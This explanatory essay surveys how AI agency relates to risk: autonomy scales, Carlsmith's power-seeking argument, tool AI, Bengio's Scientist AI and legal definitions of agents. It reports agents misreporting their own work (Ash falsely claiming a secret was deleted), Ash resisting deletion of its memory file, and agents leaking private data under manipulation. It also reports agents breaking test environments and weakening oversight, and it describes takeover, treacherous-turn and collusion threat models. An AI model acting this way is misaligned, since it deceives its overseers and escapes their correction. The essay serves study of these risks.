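Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels by how much the language model decides. At the first level, a program prints the model's answer. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

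Mitchell and colleagues then assess how 14 values fare as the level of autonomy rises. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they expect only more risk. For efficiency, they expect both gains and losses, because an accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, while an inaccurate one leaves more mistakes for people to find. Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying model and exist at every level, though autonomy can make the consequences worse. So they don't think every increase in autonomy is bad. They favour semi-autonomous systems and see no clear benefit in fully autonomous ones.

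Their best argument concerns security. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might open a connection that nobody thought to block.

However, Mitchell and colleagues based these judgments on product descriptions, surveys, news and earlier research, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It is also unclear which agents belong at the top level. A coding agent writes and runs code, which seems to put it there even if the programmer approves every command. The words "beyond predefined constraints" exclude such an agent, but then the danger comes more from the missing constraints than from writing code. An agent that writes its own programs on a sealed computer may be much safer than one that only calls ready-made tools, if one of those tools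 can access a bank account. The shopping agent that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which could empty its user's account, is dangerous because of what it can access.

They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for human checks, but it is not about agents in particular, because the computers had only issued a warning.

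### Four features that make a system more agentic

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, are more specific about what agency consists of. They treat it as a matter of degree and name four features that increase it, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification*: the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
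- *Goal-directedness*: it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions far ahead.

A student who uses a search engine still has to choose the papers and write the literature review herself. A system that did all of this from the topic alone would be more agentic. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous because they work without an operator, but have no agency because they affect only the product they are making.

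They describe kinds of harm that the features together make more likely, rather than assigning a separate harm to each feature. One is slow damage across a whole society. A recommendation system trained to keep people watching for months has an incentive to change their tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Long-term planning matters because a system rewarded only for the next click would gain nothing from a change that increases viewing later.

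Another kind of danger is the loss of collective control. Governments and companies may hand more and more decisions to systems whose reasons people can't follow, or power may concentrate among the few who build and own the systems. Power could concentrate this way without any fault in the agents, and the problem would probably be worst if they did exactly what their owners wanted.

Chan and colleagues also expect harms that nobody has identified yet, partly because of reward hacking. A program trained to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The program was goal-directed and nobody had told it how to win, but it could do no damage outside the game. Chan and colleagues worry about similar behaviour in finance, health care or law, where the same fault could do much more damage.

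### Four ways an agent can do harm

Suppose an agent that handles email for an accounting firm sends a client's tax file to a stranger. At least four things could have gone wrong:

- The agent made an *error*, such as confusing two clients with the same surname.
- Its user *misused* it. For example, a partner at the firm wanted to embarrass the client and told the agent to send the file.
- A third party *manipulated* it, perhaps by writing to it and pretending to be the client's new lawyer.
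- The agent had *misaligned goals*. It was pursuing something that the firm never wanted, and a copy of the file outside the firm's control would help.

The client's loss is the same in every case, but only a misaligned agent has a goal that conflicts with those of its principals, the people it is supposed to work for. The other cases can happen with an agent that tries to do what it is told, and in misuse the agent may work perfectly. Better identity checks would help against the false lawyer but not against the partner.

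*The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly distinguishes misuse from misalignment, and adds systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of economies and political systems, even when no single AI system behaves badly. It treats accidents as making every other kind of risk worse. Many real cases have several causes.

### What happened in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands freely and edit their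 own instructions. Each agent had an owner, and other researchers approached it as outsiders.

One outsider told Ash a secret and later asked it to delete her email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It mentioned resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option, and she approved. Ash wiped its local email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall, and said that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The outsider had pressed Ash hard, so this was partly manipulation, but wiping the setup and falsely reporting success were Ash's own errors.

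In another test, an outsider asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. An outsider also told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, but the agents had no reason to stop.

Most of the other cases involved manipulation. One researcher claimed to be short of time and persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine more private ones. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and bank details included. The researchers had made up these details.

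Ash also gave in to guilt after it named six researchers in a public post without their consent and one of them, Alex, complained. He rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash had removed all the researchers' names from its memory file and agreed to leave the Discord server. Ash refused to delete the whole file, because that would mean ceasing "to exist as a coherent agent". This resembles the self-preservation that Bostrom predicts, but deleting the file would also have been bad for Ash's owner. When the owner told Ash to stay on the server, it agreed at once.

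These failures did not require the agents to have goals of their own. The agents could wake themselves up and work through a list of tasks, but Shapira and colleagues found that they rarely did so and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may be part of the reason. The agents showed little autonomy but had broad access. A chat assistant might be just as gullible as the agent that disclosed 124 of its owner's emails, but without access to a mailbox it couldn't have disclosed them.

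The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they do. The researchers deliberately attacked early, badly configured systems. None of the cases above involves an owner misusing an agent. In another test, an agent refused to help fake an email's sender.

### Carlsmith's argument

The best-known argument that AI agents could cause a catastrophe depends on misaligned goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems with three properties:

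- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: they make plans and carry them out, in pursuit of objectives and on the basis of a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: this model is good enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people and their surroundings.

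Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner, since the model doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so we can multiply them.

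| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
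| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 gives about 0.051, hence his total of roughly 5%. These are one person's estimates from April 2021, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He warned against relying on the numbers, because trying low and high values for each premise gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%.

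All three properties are in the first premise. Suppose we become certain of the first two premises, that people can build very capable planning agents and that they have strong incentives to do so. On his 2021 figures, the other four premises then give about a 9.9% chance of catastrophe. If his later total of more than 10% left the first two premises unchanged, that chance would be over 19%. Either figure is alarming, but both are far from certainty. Much of the estimate depends on the third premise, which the power-seeking theorems support only weakly, since they don't show what goals trained systems will have.

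Carlsmith also explains why he worries about power-seeking more than other misaligned behaviour. He imagines a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, because its objectives are faulty, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer, but the system doesn't resist when engineers step in. Its existing power limits the harm it can do, whereas a power-seeking system tries to get around such limits. That limit offers less protection if people give the system a great deal of power to begin with.

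### Can we trust an agent whose goals we can read?

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language-model agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Developers can give such an agent its goal in ordinary language instead of trying to capture it in a reward, and they can read what it is trying to do because it keeps its plans and memories as text. By contrast, until someone moved the coin, nothing in the CoinRun agent's behavior showed that it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

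Their claim compares language-model agents with other powerful agents that people might build, so it doesn't imply that adding tools to a language model makes it safer. The comparison has some support. METR could learn a good deal about the Hugging Face breach because the agents had written down their doubts and plans. Investigators would have found it much harder to learn this from a network that chose moves without producing text.

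But many of those agents knowingly broke plainly worded instructions. OpenAI partly blames rewards in training, a problem that stating goals in words was supposed to ease. Being able to read the agents' reasoning didn't stop the attack either, because nobody acted on it in time.

Even a complete set of readable files can leave things out, as two OpenClaw agents show. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory file and told Alex that the record was gone, but it could still use the names because they remained in the text of its current session. Quinn repeatedly broke off mid-answer on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and reported an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues blame the model's provider, so Quinn's owner could not have predicted this from the files that set the agent's role and personality.

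Readable goals are therefore useful evidence about an agent, especially after something has gone wrong, but they don't guarantee what it will do. They will also become less useful if developers use so much reinforcement learning to train agents that the text reflects less of what determines their behaviour.

### What turns an agent into a catastrophic risk

An agent can take control from people only if it also has high capability, wide reach, misaligned goals and weak oversight. The agent Ash had wide reach and nobody approved its commands, but it was too clumsy and too obedient to threaten more than its owner's email. A capable, misaligned system that could only return text to one careful reader could affect the world only through that reader. If an agent is capable, has wide reach and does exactly what its user wants, the danger depends on the user. Good oversight can catch a misaligned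 agent before it does much damage.

These conditions are not independent, however, because a capable agent with a reason to do so can create some of the missing ones itself. This is the main reason agency matters to the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, extended their own reach and tried to weaken the oversight. A broken machine doesn't do this, because it isn't pursuing a goal.

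Developers also have reasons to make systems more agentic. Chan and colleagues expect companies with more agentic systems to spend less on labour and to find solutions that people would have missed. Armies may fear that rivals will stop waiting for human decisions, and researchers gain prestige from building more capable agents. Carlsmith thinks that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the tasks people want done, and that they could also appear in systems whose designers never asked for them. The training that makes agents capable can also teach them to cheat, even though nobody wants them to be misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that competitors may deploy systems before testing them properly, because none of them wants to be the only one to slow down.

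There are also pressures against building agents. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, for fear of what might go wrong. Carlsmith allows that narrow, specialised systems might do most of the valuable work. He imagines splitting a chief executive's planning between three systems: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third judges whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical. Together these systems pursue the company's earnings, though none does so alone. A person could take over one of the steps, which Carlsmith thinks might be a useful check. But as the other parts became faster and better, she would increasingly slow the process, and the company would have a growing incentive to replace her.

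## Are systems that are not agents safe?

A company that kept a person between an AI system's plan and its execution would be using the system as a tool. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could use even the most capable AI this way. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

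The Singularity Institute hoped to work out how to give a very powerful AI a utility function that matched what people want. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a safer kind of system. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program has no reason to trick her, because it isn't trying to get her to take any particular route.

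In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent is then instructed to carry out the action, and a tool to explain it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If a hospital wanted shorter waiting times, an agent would rebook the patients, while a tool would show the manager a new timetable. He believed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and probably in much more intelligent systems too.

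Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could report this and let a person decide whether to collect it. Someone might still build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but he thought anyone so reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too. The remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching such agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the phrase "show the user a plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. For example, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, and even experts might be unable to check the prediction. If its programmers made it choose explanations by how users react, it would choose a comforting falsehood whenever users liked that better than the truth. Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Cars, for instance,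 apply stability control without asking the driver.

His warning about explanations applies only if the program is scored on how people respond. Nobody needs to score a route planner that way, but developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. A chat assistant that only gives advice may therefore be less like Google Maps than it seems.

### Services instead of agents

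Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that AI might come to do almost everything people can do, but doubted that a single agent would do it all. He described "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, that together cover nearly every task. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing. Agents would be one class of product among many.

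In many earlier scenarios, an AI rewrote its own code until it far surpassed people. Drexler thought AI was more likely to improve as research and development was automated step by step, with specialised systems doing different parts of the work. No system would need to improve itself, and people could still guide the process. He also answered part of Yudkowsky's worry by arguing that good advice need not be optimised to make people accept it, though he allowed that competition might favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

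Drexler didn't claim that such a world would be safe. He expected advanced services to help people who intend harm, and thought there would be "enormous scope" for AI to please the people it harms. He also saw "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and several connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. For example, if a shop uses one service to set prices, another to place advertisements and a third to order stock, and each responds to the others, the shop might end up steering its customers in ways that none of the services does alone.

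### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to replace tools, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time that each trade takes at a financial firm, the firm can never more than double its trading speed, however fast its software becomes. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human partners at first improved the team's play. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square were losing more and more games.

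Gwern's second reason is that agents will be better at finding answers. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to take no actions except giving answers.

The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible systems and assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useful. It doesn't show how large the agent's advantage would be among systems people can train. Many of the choices Gwern counts as actions also happen inside a calculation. A program that concentrates on one part of a photograph is choosing how to use its computing power, but this gives it no goals in the outside world and no way to change anything there.

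The economic argument has held up better, since companies now sell many agents. *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool may recommend that it be made an agent. Suppose a manager asks a very capable system for the most economical way to run a warehouse. The system is one of the manager's resources, possibly the best one, so its honest answer may be that the manager should let it run the warehouse.

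*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a more recent version of the criticism. It argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was trained by reinforcement learning and was given tools and a task, so its behaviour is not evidence about a system trained only to predict and never rewarded for completing tasks.

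### Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is meant to be such a system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base the proposal on three "pillars of agency", each of which comes in degrees:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, which is close to what this report calls reach.
- *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome in the world to another, everything else being equal.
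- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a system needs intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness to escape human control in the ways it warns about, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. The paper proposes keeping intelligence, restricting affordances and trying to eliminate goal-directedness altogether.

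Bengio and colleagues use a stricter sense of goal-directedness than the working definition. In their view, a program that reads medical scans and gives the most accurate probability of a tumour has no goal. If its trainers counted every tumour twice, it would have a goal, because this would bias its answers in one direction. A language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own either, but it has learned to imitate people, who do. Bengio and colleagues therefore don't think that predicting human text is a safe enough basis for a very capable system.

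Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what, and weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

L is the number of bits needed to state the theory, so each extra bit halves its weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories.

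Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new drug equally well. The simpler one implies a 2% chance that the drug damages the liver. The other takes one more bit to state and implies a 90% chance. The first theory gets a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the probability of damage is 2/3 × 0.02 + 1/3 × 0.90, or about 31%. A system that adopted only the simpler theory would estimate 2%.

The system would also treat a written claim as something to explain. If the claim that a herb cures migraine appears on thousands of websites, the data show only that people wrote it. The system's theories would have to allow for reasons other than its being true, such as that the websites sell the herb.

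Several features are supposed to prevent the system from developing goals. It is trained on a fixed body of data, and none of its outputs during training change the world in a way that could raise its score. Each question has one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. It also starts afresh with every question, whereas an agent needs some lasting record of what it is pursuing.

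Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to suggest informative experiments for people to carry out and to act as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if the probability was too high.

### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues admit that their system could become an agent, or act like one, in several ways.

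| How agency could return | Safeguards they propose |
|---|---|
| A program keeps asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, and does it | A second copy that screens questions and answers, restricted access, laws |
| A user adds each answer and its results to the next question | No memory in the system itself, and the same screening |
| A prediction comes true because people read it | Questions about a world in which the answer has no effect |
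| A user asks for a plan, and the best one uses a harmful shortcut | A check on the plan, and refusal when goals conflict |
| A question assumes something impossible, so that any answer fits | Refusal when an assumption is too improbable |
| A theory of the world contains hidden goals | The preference for short theories |

The third problem can arise even if the system is completely honest. Suppose a newspaper publishes the system's prediction about a troubled bank. If the system predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts survival, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives, but the prediction it gives determines whether the bank survives. Asking how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the prediction has a single correct answer, but that answer doesn't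 forecast what will happen once it is published. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that a second copy of the system should judge whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that hidden goals are unlikely. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would divide a theory's weight by 1,024 (2^10), and the extra computation would probably make its predictions worse as well. This calculation assumes that the theory would work just as well without the goals. They say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

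Nobody knows yet whether the method works at the scale of today's leading models. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tested the inference methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a much smaller network to generate. Real systems will also only approximate the single correct answer, and the argument that there is no room for manipulation depends on how close the approximation is. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make larger systems safer as well as more accurate.

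Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources that would be essential to "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". This suggests the complete system was still some way off. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails, which they admit will not be perfectly reliable.

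### Harm without goals

Even if Scientist AI works and never acquires a goal, people could still do great harm with it. Bengio and colleagues say a user could ask it to help design a biological weapon or propaganda to influence an election. In such a case, the system may be working exactly as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company took a program that proposed new molecules and reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic ones. It then proposed thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and a person would still have needed materials, equipment and skill to turn the list into a weapon.

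A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested whether AI helps with the practical part. Beginners worked in a laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 language models, and the help had no significant effect on the trial's main measure. This is somewhat reassuring about beginners using those models, but the trial could have missed a small effect, and it is little evidence about newer models or people with laboratory training.

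A system without goals can also become part of an agent, as the first two rows of the table describe. This requires only the ability to ask the system questions, not access to its weights. In 2023 AutoGPT, an ordinary program, made GPT-4 part of an agent in much the same way. Anyone who says that a system is "not an agent" should therefore also say who can connect it to tools and what would stop them.

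Mistakes by a trusted system are another danger, as the false missile alarm of 1980 showed. The danger grows if many institutions rely on the same model. If a hundred hospitals all used one predictor, a single fault could affect every patient of a certain kind on the same day, whereas mistakes by different predictors would mostly be separate.

In the last route, people lose influence gradually, without any sudden disaster. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to care what people want. Each step may seem sensible. A city council might let a program rank planning applications because it is quicker and fairer than the staff, and after twenty years no one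 on the council may know how to judge an application without it.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a possible path to permanent disempowerment, but only if people lose every realistic way of reversing it. A council that can still dismiss the program, hire planners and change its rules has delegated a task without losing power. Nobody has shown that societies would become unable to reverse such delegation, and people have taken back powers from institutions before.

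Gradual disempowerment may also involve agents, since software that replaced most workers would have to carry out tasks, and many of the products would be language-model agents. But the argument doesn't require any system to have goals that conflict with those of the people it works for. Systems that only give advice could lead to a weaker version if people always followed the advice. Gwern notes that drivers who follow a navigation program's directions can make an area's traffic worse, though the program has only shown them a map.

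### What removing goals would achieve

Bengio and colleagues offer Scientist AI as protection against accidental loss of control to an AI system, and say that misuse also calls for laws, security measures and international treaties.

Avoiding agency would help a good deal, because a system that pursues a goal can work against the people trying to stop it. If a council's ranking program turns out to be biased, the staff can switch it off and the program won't look for a way to stay on. People who misuse a tool may resist, but police and governments have long experience of dealing with them. A capable, misaligned agent could look for a way around each new safeguard, much as the Hugging Face agents tried to get around the scorer.

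However, this protection covers only systems built this way. A safe Scientist AI at one lab does not stop a company elsewhere from training an agent, and the company has an economic reason to do so, as Gwern argued. Karnofsky's proposal had the same problem. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries would agree on restrictions more easily if they had a safer way to get many of the benefits. They intend the guardrail partly for a world in which countries don't agree.

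Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its developers would have to keep up with the fastest companies. It would also slow the agent down, although much less than a human supervisor would. Its main advantage is that it could block an action immediately, whereas before the Hugging Face breach OpenAI's staff had to decide how to respond to a warning.

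### Which catastrophes need an agent?

An AI system doesn't have to be an agent to contribute to a catastrophe. People could design a weapon with a model's help, a false warning could start a war, or humans could gradually lose influence, even if the systems involved pursue no goals. A computer worm could also cause a disaster without pursuing any. People, who are agents in every sense, are involved in all these cases and are the most likely to do the harm, so a system is not safe merely because it is not an agent.

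Three kinds of catastrophe do need an AI system that is goal-directed and can plan:

- A *takeover*, in which a system acquires power over people because power serves its goals, and prevents them from taking it back. Carlsmith's argument concerns this kind.
- A *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak so that people will trust it, and stops when it is strong enough to get what it wants without them.
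- *Collusion*, in which several systems cooperate to deceive or disable the people and programs overseeing them.

In each of these, the system has to choose actions for their consequences, often much later ones. A predictor with no preference between outcomes has no reason to hide anything or to wait. None of the three requires philosophical agency, however. If a system reliably behaved as though it wanted control of a power grid, engineers would have the same problem whether or not it acted for reasons.

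An argument that a system is safe because it isn't an agent can be a good one if it is limited to these three kinds. It then depends on whether the system has no goals and whether anyone can put it in a loop that gives it some. Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar standard for people who predict extinction. Each step from the first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, because even if AI could cause severe disruption, some people might survive and recover.

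## How do laws and regulators define autonomy and agents?

Lawmakers have usually defined "autonomy" and "agent" with legal responsibility in mind. Judges and regulators more often have to decide who is responsible for something a system has already done than assess what it might do, which is what safety arguments depend on.

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy a printer for no more than 150 dollars. The agent, which a technology company built using a language model, compares shops, picks a printer and pays with her saved card without asking her again. The printer doesn't work with her computer, and the shop won't take it back.

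### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Most of this wording comes from the OECD. In 2019 its members defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 they changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for a system that learned its objective in training. The Act uses the newer phrase. If the shopping agent had learned to favour one brand of printer, it would still fit the definition, even though nobody gave it that objective.

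Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with some ability to operate without human intervention. This is close to the working definition, but "some" sets a very low minimum. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude only systems that need full manual involvement. A system that produces an output by itself from data a person typed in has enough autonomy to qualify, so AlphaFold 3 qualifies even though it stops after every answer.

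The Act's inference requirement excludes more software than its autonomy requirement does. Under Recital 12, a program that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system. The Commission's examples of excluded software include a chess program that uses classical heuristics and has not learned from data. The Act covers a spam filter trained on old emails but not this chess program, which is among the clearest cases of goal-directedness.

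Autonomy has a different role in Annex XIII, where it helps determine which general-purpose models have "systemic risk". Providers of these models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others using the annex's criteria. One criterion covers tests of what the model can do, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".

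Feng and colleagues might object that a model has no level of autonomy until someone decides how to run it. The criterion makes more sense as a measure of how much the model could do if nobody intervened. Its drafters were right to list tools separately, since new tools can let a model affect more without making it more autonomous.

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. A provider's duties depend mainly on what its agent is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and sorting job applications, but not buying printers. National authorities in the EU have begun to issue their own guidance on agents. Spain's data protection authority published a guide in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*.

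### Agents that need no mind

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before computer scientists did. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a woman sends her assistant to buy a printer, he is her agent. She is bound by what he buys within the authority she gave him, and he owes her loyalty.

A program can't be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, limits the role to persons, who can have rights and duties, and classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

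US contract law has a separate term, "electronic agent", for programs that make deals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines it as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review or action by an individual. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition. Under UETA, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Under E-SIGN, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

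The definition requires only autonomy in the working sense, at least during the transaction. A website that sells theatre tickets automatically is an electronic agent, although it has no more of a goal than the backup script does.

Contracts usually require the parties to intend something. UETA's drafters attributed that intention to the people who set up the program, writing in their official comments that it "flows from the programming and use of the machine". They considered an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", so they held its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

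The shopping agent fits UETA's definition, so the woman has probably bought the printer. UETA lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to correct it, but here her own agent made the mistake.

If the law treats a program as only a tool, its user may have less protection than someone who employs a person. Suppose a woman's human assistant ignores her spending limit and orders a printer for 400 dollars. She can often refuse to pay, unless she led the shop to believe that he could spend that much. If a program had placed the order, she generally couldn't argue that it lacked authority. It isn't settled whether a court would let her rely on a spending limit that she gave the program but the shop couldn't see.

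She might instead blame the company that made the agent, but its terms of service may make this difficult. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, by the law firm Dickinson Wright (2026), describes one large provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. However, in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, Hill (2026) reports that a New York state enforcement attorney warned that such terms might not fully protect the makers of an agent that mishandles users' money. Consumers might sue them for selling a faulty product.

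### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on another page of the website. When Air Canada refused the claim, Moffatt took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small disputes.

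Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

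The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. Rivers therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had any kind of agency. His decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a program that only answered questions. But if the shop's own chatbot had told the woman that the printer would work with her computer, the shop would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

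Regulators in Britain and the United States have since taken a similar position. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that "you are responsible" if an agent they use does something illegal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), this applies even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. The guidance isn't binding, but according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, it treats AI agents the same way as a company's human agents.

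The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, thinks companies use human-like language about agents to protect themselves from liability. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* as saying that when a tool does as it is told, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" This reasoning is less helpful when an agent does something that nobody told it to do.

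### Regulators' texts on agents in 2026

The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 the DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a discussion paper that it said was not policy. The paper defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and agentic AI as systems of such agents that interact autonomously to achieve their objectives.

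The word "increasingly" sets no threshold, and the DRCF says that most agents in use still need close supervision. Its definition also covers systems other than language models, so a recommender system can count as an agent. On a strict reading, the woman's single agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI.

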